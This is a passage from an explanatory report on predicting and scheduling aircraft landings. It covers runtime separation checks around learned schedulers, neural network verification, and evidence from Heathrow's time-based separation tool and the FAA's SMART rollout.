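The miss is 1 if the buffer was too small and 0 if it was large enough, and *γ* sets how fast the method reacts. One miss lowers the miss rate that the method aims for, which lengthens the buffer, and it takes 49 successes to reverse the change.

*Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction* applied this to about two years of forecasts of traffic into the Netherlands. The intervals were much narrower than those from a simple statistical margin, and their coverage came closer to the target. Errors matter less in traffic forecasting than in spacing, though. For spacing, the adaptive method adjusts to a change only after some gaps have already been too small. Its long-run guarantee is again an average over all flights, so a run of misses on one rare type could go unnoticed among thousands of A320s.

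### Scheduling with predicted landing times

An arrival manager can also pass predictions to an optimiser, which chooses the landing order and times. In this two-step design, called predict-then-optimise, only the predictor uses learning. How well it works depends on how early the predictions have to be made.

Förster and Fricke's best model had an average score of 16.3 seconds on a measure that equals the mean absolute error when the model gives a single number. For an accurate bell curve, that score corresponds to a standard deviation of about 29 seconds. If two aircraft each have that uncertainty, a scheduler must add 84 seconds to the minimum gap to keep the chance of falling below it at 2 percent. That is more than the 69-second minimum between two Mediums in the earlier table. If both aircraft meet the same wind and share half of their error variance, the added time drops to 59 seconds.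 With the 6.3-second error on final approach and no shared wind, it drops to 18 seconds.

So a scheduler that adds enough buffer to protect every gap when aircraft are at the edge of the terminal area would waste more runway time than it could save by reordering. It makes more sense to settle the order early, with little or no buffer, and let controllers or a spacing tool set the gaps on final approach. Better early predictions still help with the order, and Dalmau, Trzmiel and Kirby (2025) merge several trained models to improve them in *Combining Machine Learning Models to Improve Estimated Time of Arrival Predictions*.

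Uncertain predictions can also cause a scheduler to misjudge conflicts. *Effect of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on a Probablistic Debunching Concept* (2022) uses past errors in EUROCONTROL's arrival predictions to estimate the probability that two flights will reach the start of the approach too close together. A genetic algorithm then delays flights en route to reduce the bunching. The estimated probability rose as the flights neared the approach, because the predictions became more certain.

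Suppose two flights are predicted to land 60 seconds apart but need 90 seconds of separation. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the chance that they end up less than 90 seconds apart is 17 percent. If the standard deviation is 30 seconds, the chance is 76 percent. A scheduler that acts only above 50 percent would ignore this pair while the standard deviation is 5 minutes, when a small speed change could still fix the spacing.

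Finally, a predictor with a 2 percent error rate over all past flights can have a higher rate among the pairs that an optimiser puts together, because the optimiser selects for optimistic errors. The Paris tool does the same when it takes the smaller of two predictions. If ten landing orders would all take equally long, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the order that looks shortest will on average look 31 seconds shorter than it really is. An engineer can't measure the error rate for the optimiser's pairs on past flights, because nobody flew the optimiser's order.

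## What a separation check around a learned scheduler can prove

An engineer can put a separation check, a short piece of conventional code, between a learned scheduler and the controller. Before any aircraft flies a new schedule, the check compares the planned landing times with the separation minima and passes the schedule on only if they comply.

### A proof that does not depend on the network

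The core of a separation check is two loops, one over every pair of landing times and one over the time windows. An engineer can prove that any schedule that passes both obeys every rule in the table. The proof holds even if the network that produced the schedule was trained on another airport's traffic or outputs random numbers.

Checking separation only between consecutive aircraft isn't enough when the separation times break the triangle inequality, as they can when take-offs share the runway. *Column Generation with Domain-Independent Dynamic Programming* (2025) makes the same point for schedules with several runways.

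Engineers have no similar proof for the network itself. They normally trace each part of an aviation program to a requirement and test until every part of the code has run. Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this fails for neural networks because nobody chose the individual weights to meet a requirement, and a few tests can run all the code, so full coverage reveals little. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) therefore recommends enclosing the learned component in software that detects unsafe behaviour and switches to a safe alternative. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, describes a similar arrangement.

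The proof for the check holds only if the separation table and the aircraft types in the flight data are correct. If a flight plan lists a Heavy as a Medium, the check lets a Medium land 69 seconds behind it instead of 157. The network reads the same flight plan, so it would make the same mistake.

### Shielding and runtime assurance

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of enclosure "shielding". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two types of shield, one that gives the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from and one that corrects an unsafe choice. The action masks described earlier are shields of the first type, and the repair code in the Orly scheduler works like the second.

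Control engineers call this kind of check runtime assurance. In the standard design, the Simplex architecture, a monitor detects an imminent violation and a backup controller takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. Some engineers verify the backup thoroughly in advance, while others have the software compute safe paths during flight and return to the latest one when necessary.

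Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the second approach can work even if nobody has verified either controller. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 fighters occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the runtime checks prevented collisions.

Cofer describes a demonstration with a Boeing test aircraft. When another aircraft came too close, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a way to avoid it. The assurance software predicted the paths of both aircraft under each plan and selected a plan. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and a network that engineers had deliberately made defective. Cofer does not report the number of runs or how often the software chose the conventional plan, so the demonstration provides no failure rate.

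### A legal landing can leave no legal schedule

Like an action mask, a separation check that looks at one landing at a time can accept a landing that leaves another aircraft with no legal time to land. Suppose three aircraft have these time windows, in seconds.

| Aircraft | Class | Earliest landing | Latest landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heavy | 0 | 150 |
| B | Medium | 60 | 170 |
| C | Medium | 0 | 80 |

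As before, the minimum separations are 157 seconds for a Medium behind a Heavy, 69 for a Medium behind a Medium and 60 for a Heavy behind a Medium. If A lands at 0, C cannot land before 157 seconds, but its window closes at 80.

Only one of the six possible orders works.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C cannot land before 226 |
| A, C, B | C cannot land before 157 |
| B, A, C | C cannot land before 277 |
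| B, C, A | C cannot land before 129 |
| C, A, B | B cannot land before 217 |
| C, B, A | all three land legally, at 0, 69 and 129 |

A check could look one landing further ahead and test whether each remaining aircraft still has a legal time. It would then reject A at 0. But suppose the scheduler proposes C first, at 50 seconds. The check accepts this because A and B, each considered on its own, could legally land next, A at 110 or B at 119. If B lands next, however, A has to wait until 179, and if A lands next, B has to wait until 267. Either way, the last aircraft would miss its window. For all three to fit, C must land by 21 seconds.

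The same problem occurs in delivery routing. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, trained networks to plan a route on which one vehicle reaches every customer within a time window. Travel time between customers plays the same role as the separation minimum between aircraft. They showed that blocking only the currently illegal steps can lead to dead ends, and that working out exactly which steps are safe for the rest of the route is NP-hard. Their method looks one step ahead and penalises violations in the reward. It cut the rate of invalid routes by up to 94 percent but does not guarantee a valid one.

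*Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes a system's safe region, the states that break no rule, from a smaller recovery region, the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. Landing A at 0 leaves the system in the safe region but outside the recovery region.

### Keeping a complete schedule in reserve

A scheduler can avoid dead ends by giving the separation check a schedule for every aircraft in the queue. If the network proposes only the next landing, a fast exact algorithm such as Balakrishnan and Chandran's can try to schedule the remaining aircraft, and the check then tests the full schedule.

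Engineers wouldn't have to verify the exact algorithm, only the separation check, which is short. A bug in the algorithm could make the system reject a good proposal, but any illegal schedule it produced would still fail the check.

If a proposal fails, the system can keep the last complete schedule that passed. The Orly scheduler does something similar after seven failed repairs. This works only until the traffic changes, because the old schedule does not include a flight that has just come into range. If debris closes the runway for the first 30 seconds in the example above, no landing order works any more, because C had to land by 21.

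In that case the controller has to give an aircraft a later time window. *LMask* (2025) points out that a delivery vehicle with only a capacity limit never gets stuck, because it can always return to the depot. Aircraft can fly a holding pattern or make a go-around, which keeps them safely apart as long as they have fuel and there is room to hold.

These escapes take time. Suppose A has already landed at 0 and C flies one holding pattern, which takes about four minutes. The three aircraft then land at 0, 157 and 240 seconds. The last landing is 111 seconds later than in the order C, B, A. One more Medium, which needs 69 seconds, could have landed in that time. The controller also has another aircraft to hold, and C has less fuel left if something else goes wrong.

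### Planned gaps and delivered gaps

The check applies to intended landing times, but the actual gaps depend on the wind, the aircraft's speeds and how quickly pilots respond. If a Heavy lands 8 seconds late and the Medium behind it lands 10 seconds early, a planned gap of 157 seconds shrinks to 139, a loss of 0.65 miles at 130 knots. The Medium is then too close to the Heavy, even though the check worked as designed.

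If every aircraft landed within 10 seconds of its planned time, adding 20 seconds to each minimum would guarantee that the delivered gaps met the original minimums. The gap between two Mediums would then be 89 seconds instead of 69, and the runway could handle 40 of them an hour instead of 52. But no airport can guarantee that an aircraft will never be more than 10 seconds off. A statistical buffer instead allows a small error rate, so the check can prove that planned gaps meet the minimums, but how often delivered gaps meet them remains an estimate.

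A check also relies on the positions and speeds it receives. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested what happens when these are wrong. They simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time, which had to stay 100 m apart. A trained program adjusted each drone's speed while an adversary distorted the drones' satellite-derived positions by up to 60 m along each axis.

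Zongo and Wei compared two safety filters. Both first worked out the most dangerous traffic picture consistent with the distorted data. One filter then overrode any speed command that broke a safety condition for the next second. It almost always found a command that met the condition, but the drones came too close about as often as without a filter. The other filter gave the dangerous picture to the trained program and used its output. At the best setting, that reduced the average number of near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per run. But when the position data were accurate, the same filter raised the average from 0.02 to 0.08 because it made the program too cautious.

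Zongo and Wei think the overrides broke up sequences of speed changes that the program had learned for resolving conflicts over many seconds. They also point out that, of the two methods, only overriding commands has a guarantee that could go into a formal safety case, but in their simulation that guarantee didn't make the drones safer. This is one result with a hand-written condition and only three speed commands, so it doesn't show that overriding always fails. Engineers could use both methods in a landing scheduler by giving the network pessimistic arrival times and still checking its schedule against the minima.

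### Deriving a gap from speed limits

Engineers can prove a minimum delivered spacing if they assume limits on how fast each aircraft flies. Suppose every aircraft takes 225 seconds to fly the last 10 miles, an average of 160 knots, and its ground speed stays between 140 and 180 knots. Spacing is smallest when the leader flies slowly first and the follower flies fast first.

After 112.5 seconds, a leader at 140 knots has covered 4.375 miles. A follower that started 75 seconds later at 180 knots has covered 1.875 miles. The gap is 2.5 miles, the radar minimum, and no other combination of speeds within the limits makes it smaller, so a 75-second interval is sufficient. If both aircraft flew at a steady 160 knots, about 56 seconds would be enough. The uncertainty about speed therefore adds 19 seconds per landing, which lowers the maximum rate from 64 landings an hour to 48.

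Pruekprasert, Nakadai and Nishinari (2026), in *Safety-Assured Arrival Scheduling in Sequential UAM Corridor Sections*, proved a general version for air taxis flying in single file through a corridor with several sections, each with its own speed limits and a fixed travel time. They showed that a vehicle's position always lies between two extreme paths, one slow then fast and the other fast then slow. The distance between the leader's slowest path and the follower's fastest path changes at a constant rate until one of these paths changes speed, so the program has to check the distance only at those moments.

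The example corridor is 2 km long, and its speed limits fall from 60–85 m/s in the first section to 15–30 m/s in the last. To stay 300 m apart, vehicles must enter 13.3 seconds apart. Waiting for each vehicle to leave the corridor before admitting the next would take 42.1 seconds. A laptop computed each gap in under 0.003 seconds. In simulations, vehicles with these gaps never came closer than the required distance, while vehicles that entered without scheduled gaps collided in every test where the required distance was 800 m or less.

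The proof depends on the speed limits and the section times. If a vehicle can reach the entrance up to *ε* seconds early or late, Pruekprasert and colleagues add 2*ε* to the gap. Their method does not yet handle merging traffic. To use it for landings, engineers would also need ground-speed limits for each aircraft type in the day's wind. A 30-knot headwind would take the aircraft in the example above outside their limits.

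An earlier study, *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (Pruekprasert and Nakadai, 2025), simulated a 5 km corridor with a minimum speed of 60 m/s. No vehicles collided when all of them obeyed the limits. In another test, the first vehicle broke a limit by braking hard for ten seconds, as if an intruder had entered the corridor. With eight vehicles, 23 percent of these runs ended in a collision at a safety distance of 200 m, and 18.5 percent did at 800 m.

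A different rule, which increases the distance with speed so that the follower can always brake in time, prevented every collision. But in normal traffic, the last of eight vehicles left the corridor after 191 seconds on average, compared with 142 seconds under the 200 m rule. An airliner on final approach can't slow down that much, so it relies on going around if its leader brakes too early.

### Verifying the neural network itself

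Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a trained network directly. Most of this work in aviation has used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that looks up turn advisories in a large table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), even a reduced version of the table takes more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

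These networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a solver fixes which case applies to each neuron, the network becomes linear arithmetic. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases, so the solver has to rule out huge numbers at once. A solver called Reluplex used this approach on ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

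Researchers still use the same problem to compare tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons. Four properties are tested on every network and six others on a single network each, for a total of 186 tests.

Each proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Cofer reports a similar analysis of Boeing's collision-avoidance network. The solver confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Verification is useful even for a network with a monitor around it because it can reveal this kind of unintended behaviour.

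Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, argue that collision-avoidance neural networks cannot be certified for aircraft unless engineers verify them exhaustively. Christensen and colleagues tried to meet that standard by running networks on every grid point of simplified, open-source collision-avoidance tables. Wherever a network was wrong, a small lookup table stored the correct answer. In their best designs, the networks were right on at least 97 percent of the points, and the network and lookup table together were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres.

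The combined system gives the right answer at every grid point. Real aircraft fly between the points, so the system's safety also depends on how the software rounds their positions. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second.

This method needs a complete table of correct answers, which a landing scheduler doesn't have. If each of 20 aircraft has one of three wake categories and an earliest landing time given to the nearest minute over half an hour, there are more than 10²¹ possible queues, before counting time windows or wind.

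The closest work on a scheduler is *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* by Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), which analysed Decima, a graph neural network that decides which job a computing cluster runs next. Decima has more than 100 layers when written out, while most verification tools were built for fewer than 20. Wu and colleagues proved that in many cases, but not all, a user could not get a job scheduled sooner by misreporting its details. The proofs cover only a limited number of decisions, and only inputs close to a given set of jobs.

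None of these studies verifies a landing scheduler, but a proof like Wu's could be useful for one. A separation check does not stop an airline from overstating its delay costs to get an earlier slot, or a network from putting an aircraft in distress last. Engineers could try to prove that neither happens in traffic similar to a recorded afternoon. A proof for all traffic looks much harder, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends runtime checks where complete verification of a realistic learned system is infeasible.

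### What remains for the learned part to do

A learned scheduler may add little to a good separation check. An exact algorithm that can complete a partial schedule can usually build a whole one too, and Lin and Yang's does so within seconds. If arrival times are known, a network can at best match the schedule from a good exact algorithm and produce it a few seconds faster. This objection seems right for the kind of problem in most published tests.

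The argument is weaker when flights arrive early or late. A network trained on uncertain arrivals might choose an order that needs fewer changes later. To show this, researchers would have to compare the network with an exact algorithm that recomputes the schedule whenever new predictions arrive, using the same check and the same delays for both. Neither Maru nor Jiang and colleagues made that comparison.

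Rejected schedules also reduce the benefit of using a network. Suppose the network's schedules allow 47 landings an hour when they pass the check, and when they fail, the system falls back on first come, first served, which allows 34. If the check rejects 30 percent of the schedules, the average is about 43 an hour. With a good exact algorithm as the fallback, rejections would lower the average much less, but the network would also improve less on the fallback.

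Strict blocking during training can also make a network worse. In *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026), a network trained with all illegal steps blocked learned quickly but stopped improving. One trained without blocking learned more slowly and found much better delivery routes. A final step after training then used blocking to ensure that every reported route was valid. The equivalent for landings would be to train the network with more freedom and apply the full check to everything it proposes in operation.

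Before relying on the network, an airport could measure how much it adds by running the network, the check and an exact algorithm on the same live traffic, without sending any schedules to controllers. The airport would record the share of the network's schedules that the check rejects, and compare the accepted schedules with the exact algorithm's on landing rate and delay. If the difference is close to zero, the airport can use the exact algorithm and avoid having to assure the network.

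## Controller simulations and live operations

A separation check tests planned landing times, but controllers then have to produce the planned gaps between real aircraft. Researchers study this step in real-time simulations, in which working controllers handle simulated traffic at normal speed. Controllers have also used a separation delivery tool to space live traffic at Heathrow for more than ten years. The tool uses a fixed formula, not a learned model, but the simulations and the Heathrow experience show how controllers work with software that marks how close two aircraft may fly.

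### What Heathrow's controllers see

Under time-based separation, controllers can't convert the fixed times into miles for every pair of aircraft as the wind changes, so NATS and the technology company Leidos built a tool to do it. The tool draws a marker on the final approach line behind each aircraft, and the controller keeps the next aircraft behind the marker.

*Validation of the Time Based Separation concept at London Heathrow Airport* (Morris, Peters and Choroba, 2013) describes the calculation. Each pair of wake categories has a reference time, such as 113 seconds for an A320 behind a Heavy. The tool assumes that the follower flies at an indicated 160 knots until it is 4 miles from the runway. It adjusts that speed for the current wind and calculates how far the follower would travel in the reference time. These are some of the resulting distances, in nautical miles.

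| Headwind | Ground speed | 90-second pair | 113-second pair | 135-second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 knots | 160 knots | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 15 knots | 150 knots | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 25 knots | 140 knots | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

In a light tailwind, the marker is further back than the old separation distance. The calculation doesn't use the follower's actual speed, so an aircraft that flies faster than the assumed profile still narrows the gap, as it did under the distance rules.

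The tool needs accurate wind data, and ordinary weather data were not good enough. According to International Airport Review, the developers built a service that calculates the wind on the glide path from data that each landing aircraft transmits, and they tested it for more than a year before the tool went live. The design also requires the marker to show the largest limit, whether from wake, radar, the runway or a gap that the tower wants for a runway inspection.

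### The 2012 simulations

NATS tested a prototype on its approach simulator over 13 days in February and March 2012. Ten Heathrow approach controllers and one tower controller worked through 51 runs with nine traffic samples and 14 wind profiles, some of them extremely challenging. In matched runs, the same controllers handled the same wind twice, once with distance rules and once with the prototype. The order alternated so that practice would not favour either method.

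The landing rate rose in all eleven matched comparisons. If the tool made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries. The average gain was two landings an hour and the largest was five. The official summary, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Time Based Separation (TBS)*, reports the largest gain but not the average. The average does not predict the gain over a year, because the simulations did not use Heathrow's usual mix of winds.

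The share of aircraft pairs that were too close fell by almost half. NATS measured the gaps 4 miles from the runway. With the tool, accuracy improved for pairs with a wake minimum and was unchanged for the others.

Twelve controllers then tested the tool in a tower simulator in July 2012, in 31 runs over seven days. They coped easily with the higher landing rates. But gaps at the runway threshold were no more accurate than under the distance rules, possibly because aircraft slow to different landing speeds over the last 4 miles, when controllers have few ways left to adjust the gap.

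The tower exercise also found no significant difference in go-arounds, wake warnings or late landing clearances, but this is weak evidence of safety. Eight one-hour runs with 40 landings each would contain 320 landings. If 1 landing in 300 ends in a go-around, we would expect about one in the whole exercise, so a doubling of the rate could go undetected.

Simulations of this size are better at catching common errors than rare ones. Suppose 4 percent of pairs are too close under the old method and 2 percent with a tool. An experiment needs about 1,100 pairs, or 28 hours of traffic, under each method for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the error affects only 1 pair in 10,000 and the tool halves that rate, the experiment needs about 470,000 pairs, or nearly 12,000 hours, under each method.

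Controllers reported the same workload with and without the tool. Final approach controllers were slightly less aware of the overall situation, though the difference was not statistically significant. They looked more at the markers and less at the flight strips, which list each aircraft's details, so they knew less about aircraft types, wake categories and the position of the aircraft ahead. Tower controllers also relied less on the strips. Morris and colleagues concluded that the tool must be highly accurate and reliable because controllers trust it so much.

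### When the marker is missing or wrong

The approach exercise included 19 runs with planned disturbances, such as emergencies, blocked runways, missed approaches, wrong landing sequences and failed markers. There were about a dozen kinds of disturbance, so most probably came up only once or twice. Runs like these can show that a procedure is workable, but not how often controllers would make mistakes using it.

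The procedures depend on what has failed. If the wind service stops, new markers show the ordinary distance minima. If the landing sequence in the tool is unreliable, controllers switch the markers off and go back to the distance minima. If the markers suddenly disappear, controllers may keep the gaps they have already set up if both the approach and tower controllers think it is safe, but they use the distance minima for the aircraft that follow.

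In a 25-knot headwind, an A320 correctly placed 4.4 miles behind a Heavy would be 0.6 miles short of the distance minimum as soon as the markers vanished. Each later pair of this kind needs the extra 0.6 miles, which takes 15 seconds to fly at 140 knots. After ten such pairs, the last aircraft lands two and a half minutes later than planned, and controllers who have just lost their tool have to slow it down or send it on a longer path.

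A wrong marker can be more dangerous than a missing one because it looks normal. Suppose the tool's sequence has one A320 following another in light wind, so it allows 60 seconds and puts the marker 2.7 miles behind the leader. If a controller has changed the order and the leader is actually a Heavy, the A320 needs 113 seconds, or 5 miles. A controller who checks the flight strip will catch the mistake, but the simulations suggest that controllers check the strips less when they have markers.

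The tool therefore needs every late change to the landing sequence, and the design requires it to track missed approaches and runway switches automatically. A learned scheduler that kept improving its sequence would make more late changes. The markers would have to be updated with each change before a controller used them, and the system would need to freeze the order of aircraft already turning onto final approach.

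Finer separation rules make the fallback harder still. Without the display, controllers can't apply the pair-by-pair minima and would have to use a coarser table. Some aircraft already on the approach, such as an A320 3.5 miles behind an A330, would then be closer than that table allows.

A two-week exercise also can't show how controllers' skills change over ten years. A controller who qualified at Heathrow after 2015 may never have spaced traffic in a strong wind without markers outside a simulator. One way to measure any loss of skill would be to give controllers the same simulated marker failure every year and count the pairs that end up too close. A rising count would mean that the fallback in the safety case was getting weaker, even if the tool had never failed in live use.

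### EUROCONTROL's LORD and later simulations

In the first Heathrow design, controllers judged how much space to add for compression. EUROCONTROL's tool, LORD (Leading Optimised Runway Delivery), calculates this space and shows it as the second mark described earlier. LORD's alerts cover an aircraft's speed, a wrong sequence and a follower that is catching up (Cappellazzo, *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions*). They address the failures that worried the Heathrow team, but controllers still have to notice the alerts and act on them.

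EUROCONTROL and the Austrian provider Austro Control tested the tool in a simulation that, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, combined time-based separation with pair-by-pair wake minima. Take-offs and landings shared the runway, so controllers had to leave gaps between landings for departures. The simulation was part of the LORD programme, according to Airport Technology. Controllers and engineers from other countries, including Ireland, Britain, France and Sweden, observed the briefings.

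Other teams had already tested parts of the same idea. In early 2016, EUROCONTROL, the manufacturer Thales and the French provider DSNA ran a simulation with pair-by-pair minima and compression marks, and took a first look at smaller gaps in favourable wind. NATS tested pair-by-pair minima and compression marks for Heathrow, then added a 2-mile radar minimum. The SESAR Joint Undertaking rated time-based separation at the last research stage before industrial development. It rated compression marks one stage lower, where a project has to show only that the concept is feasible. NATS and Leidos later ran Heathrow simulations with pair-by-pair minima, the 2-mile radar minimum and runway occupancy, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

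These displays mark where an aircraft should be on final approach, but they don't show how to get it there from 30 miles out. *Visual Interface for Time-Based Separation in Approach Air Traffic Control* describes a display that shows which turns and speeds remain possible from the moment an aircraft enters the terminal area, and leaves the choice to the controller. Eight people with knowledge of air traffic control compared it with the NATS display, and their efficiency improved with the new one, though eight participants are too few to support a safety claim. A learned scheduler would face the same problem as the earlier displays, because it could give a controller a good landing time that is hard to meet. The controller would then have to find a way to meet it or reject it.

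### Landings recovered in strong wind

NATS introduced its time-based separation tool at Heathrow in phases from March 2015. About 40 aircraft land there in a normal hour, but a windy day could cut that to 32, according to NATS's *World first ‘Time Based Separation’ goes live at Heathrow* (2015).

On 30 March there was a 35-knot headwind on final approach. Martin Rolfe, then chief executive of NATS, said that the landing rate would previously have dropped to 36 an hour but stayed at around 38. NATS's *TBS on track to save 80,000 minutes of delay at Heathrow* presents this as a success, which it was, although the time-based separation tool recovered only about half of the four landings an hour that would otherwise have been lost.

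The radar minimum probably explains part of the rest. Most pairs at a large airport have no wake minimum, but the tool still cannot put them closer than 2.5 miles. In a 35-knot headwind, aircraft that normally have a ground speed of 160 knots slow to about 130, and 2.5 miles takes them 69 seconds. A 60-second gap would be 2.2 miles, which the radar rule forbids. This is why NATS went on to simulate a 2-mile radar minimum.

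Later figures come from the NATS announcements *Mind the gap*, which covers the first year, and *Enhanced time based separation scheduled for arrival early 2018*, which covers the period up to 2017. In March 2018 NATS added wake categories from EUROCONTROL's RECAT-EU scheme, and ADS's *Enhanced TBS adds resilience to Heathrow operations* (2018) gives the results of the first four months. Heathrow has used the full pair-by-pair minima since December 2024, and NATS reported in August 2025 that the morning landing rate had risen from 39.32 to 40.57 an hour.

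| Period | Conditions | Extra landings an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 simulation | selected winds | 2 on average, 5 at most |
| First year in use | strong-wind days | 2.9 |
| 2015 to 2017 | headwind above 20 knots | 2.6 |
| 2015 to 2017 | all winds | 0.8 |
| First four months with new categories, 2018 | all winds | 1.4 |
| Pair-by-pair minima, 2025 | mornings | 1.25 |

The rows have different baselines, so they don't add up to a total. They suggest that the simulations correctly predicted the size of the effect in strong winds. The forecast for pair-by-pair minima was less accurate. In 2017 NATS expected two to three more landings an hour, but the mornings gained 1.25. In NATS's *Pairwise Separation*, Dale Reeson, Heathrow's director of operations, said that the change added one arrival an hour at certain times of day. Reeson also said that arrivals performance in 2025 was about 80 percent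 better than the year before. He called pair-by-pair separation one of the biggest reasons, but airlines and ground handlers also changed their work, so the 80 percent doesn't measure the effect of the tool alone.

NATS said in 2017 that the tool had cut headwind delays by 62 percent, and NATS's *Celebrating 10 years of Time-Based Separation, delivering environmental and operational benefits* (2025) gives the same figure for the whole decade. The effect may have stayed constant, or the anniversary release may have reused the early estimate. The saving in holding time is easier to interpret. It was 1.5 million minutes over the decade, which is 150,000 minutes a year, or roughly 40 seconds per landing in a normal year.

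These results come from NATS and Leidos, which also market the tool to other airports. I still expect the direction of the results to be right, because it follows from simple arithmetic about headwinds and all eleven simulated comparisons agree with it. I am less confident in the sizes of the effects.

According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, Toronto was already using the time-based separation tool when the Dutch air traffic control provider LVNL introduced it at Amsterdam together with new wake categories. Gatwick also has time-based separation, and Cappellazzo lists interest or plans at Vienna, Copenhagen, Dublin, Istanbul, Paris-Charles de Gaulle and several other airports.

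### Wake encounters before and after

Before the launch, NATS used lidar records to estimate the probability that a vortex would still be near the approach path when the next aircraft arrived. Its analysts compared the old and new rules, assuming that every aircraft flew exactly at the minimum separation. They would accept the new rules if the probability across all winds rose by no more than 5 percentage points. The largest rise that Morris and colleagues found was 3.9 points. In moderate and strong winds, the probability under the new rules stayed below its level under the old rules in light wind.

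There was little evidence for the smallest aircraft. Of 104,201 wake tracks, only 81 came from a Heavy followed by a Light, and 2 from an A380 followed by a Light. The analysts left out pairs with too few tracks.

After a year of operation, NATS reported no increase in wake encounters or go-arounds. By 2017 it was reporting 30 percent fewer wake encounters below 6,000 feet in the first full year, and 30 percent fewer spacing-related go-arounds than in the year before the launch. The two announcements may differ on wake encounters because their figures cover slightly different periods.

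A fall in wake encounters is plausible even though the gaps between aircraft shrank. They shrank mainly in strong winds, when wakes are least likely to linger. Pilots report most wake encounters in light winds, when the time-based rule keeps spacing the same or slightly increases it. Controllers using markers also put fewer aircraft too close together.

But the 30 percent drop is given without the number of reports behind it. If encounters fell from 40 a year to 28, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about one time in eleven with no change in the true rate. If they fell from 100 to 70, the chance is about one in 75. Pilots may also have reported differently after airlines briefed them on the new procedure, which could just as easily have raised the count as lowered it.

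Accidents are too rare to settle the question. If controllers used the tool for two million landings without a wake accident, the 3/*N* bound on the accident rate would be 1.5 in a million. The rules also changed during that time, and the pair-by-pair minima have been in use for only two years, or fewer than half a million landings, which gives a bound of more than 6 in a million. If a learned predictor replaced the tool's fixed speed assumption, none of the earlier landings would count toward its bound.

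### SMART: planning flights before take-off

FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), published on 22 June, announced a contract with the software company Air Space Intelligence for Flow Management Data and Services, which will supply the data for the FAA's national command centre, and SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories). BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) puts the contract at $875 million. This is the largest recent deployment of AI in American air traffic management, but it does not address the spacing between landing aircraft.

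SMART uses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict where too many flights will need the same airspace or runway. It then recommends different routes or different departure and arrival times, mostly before the aircraft take off. The FAA expects the two systems to find some problems weeks or months ahead. According to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, the recommendations draw on 200 data streams. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, at the launch in September, that the users are traffic managers. They balance the number of flights against the space available, while controllers keep individual aircraft apart.

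The first demonstration was to focus on high-level en-route airspace and expand as the FAA validated the process, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. The FAA says its specialists validate the recommendations and controllers make the final decisions. A bad recommendation therefore could not by itself reduce a separation minimum, but it could send too many flights through one sector and overload its controller.

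SMART could still change the landing problem by spreading arrivals more evenly. Fewer aircraft would then queue for the runway at once, so a better landing order would save less time. If SMART gets the timing wrong, controllers will face the kind of bunching that arrival managers are designed to reduce.

According to BigGo Finance, the September pilot in Washington airspace rerouted 180 flights and saved about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each, or about 30 hours of flying in total. The saving for the whole system could be smaller, because a flight that arrives ten minutes sooner may take a landing slot from another. Measuring it would require adding up the delays of all flights, including those SMART did not reroute. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a serious problem, the true rate of such problems could be as high as 1.7 percent.

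Twenty-five members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the deployment. The agency still extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres in November, as Pope (2026) reported in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*. The lawmakers were concerned about testing and oversight, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, and House Democrats have also turned to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Other critics say the tool will not solve bigger problems with air traffic control, as Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*.

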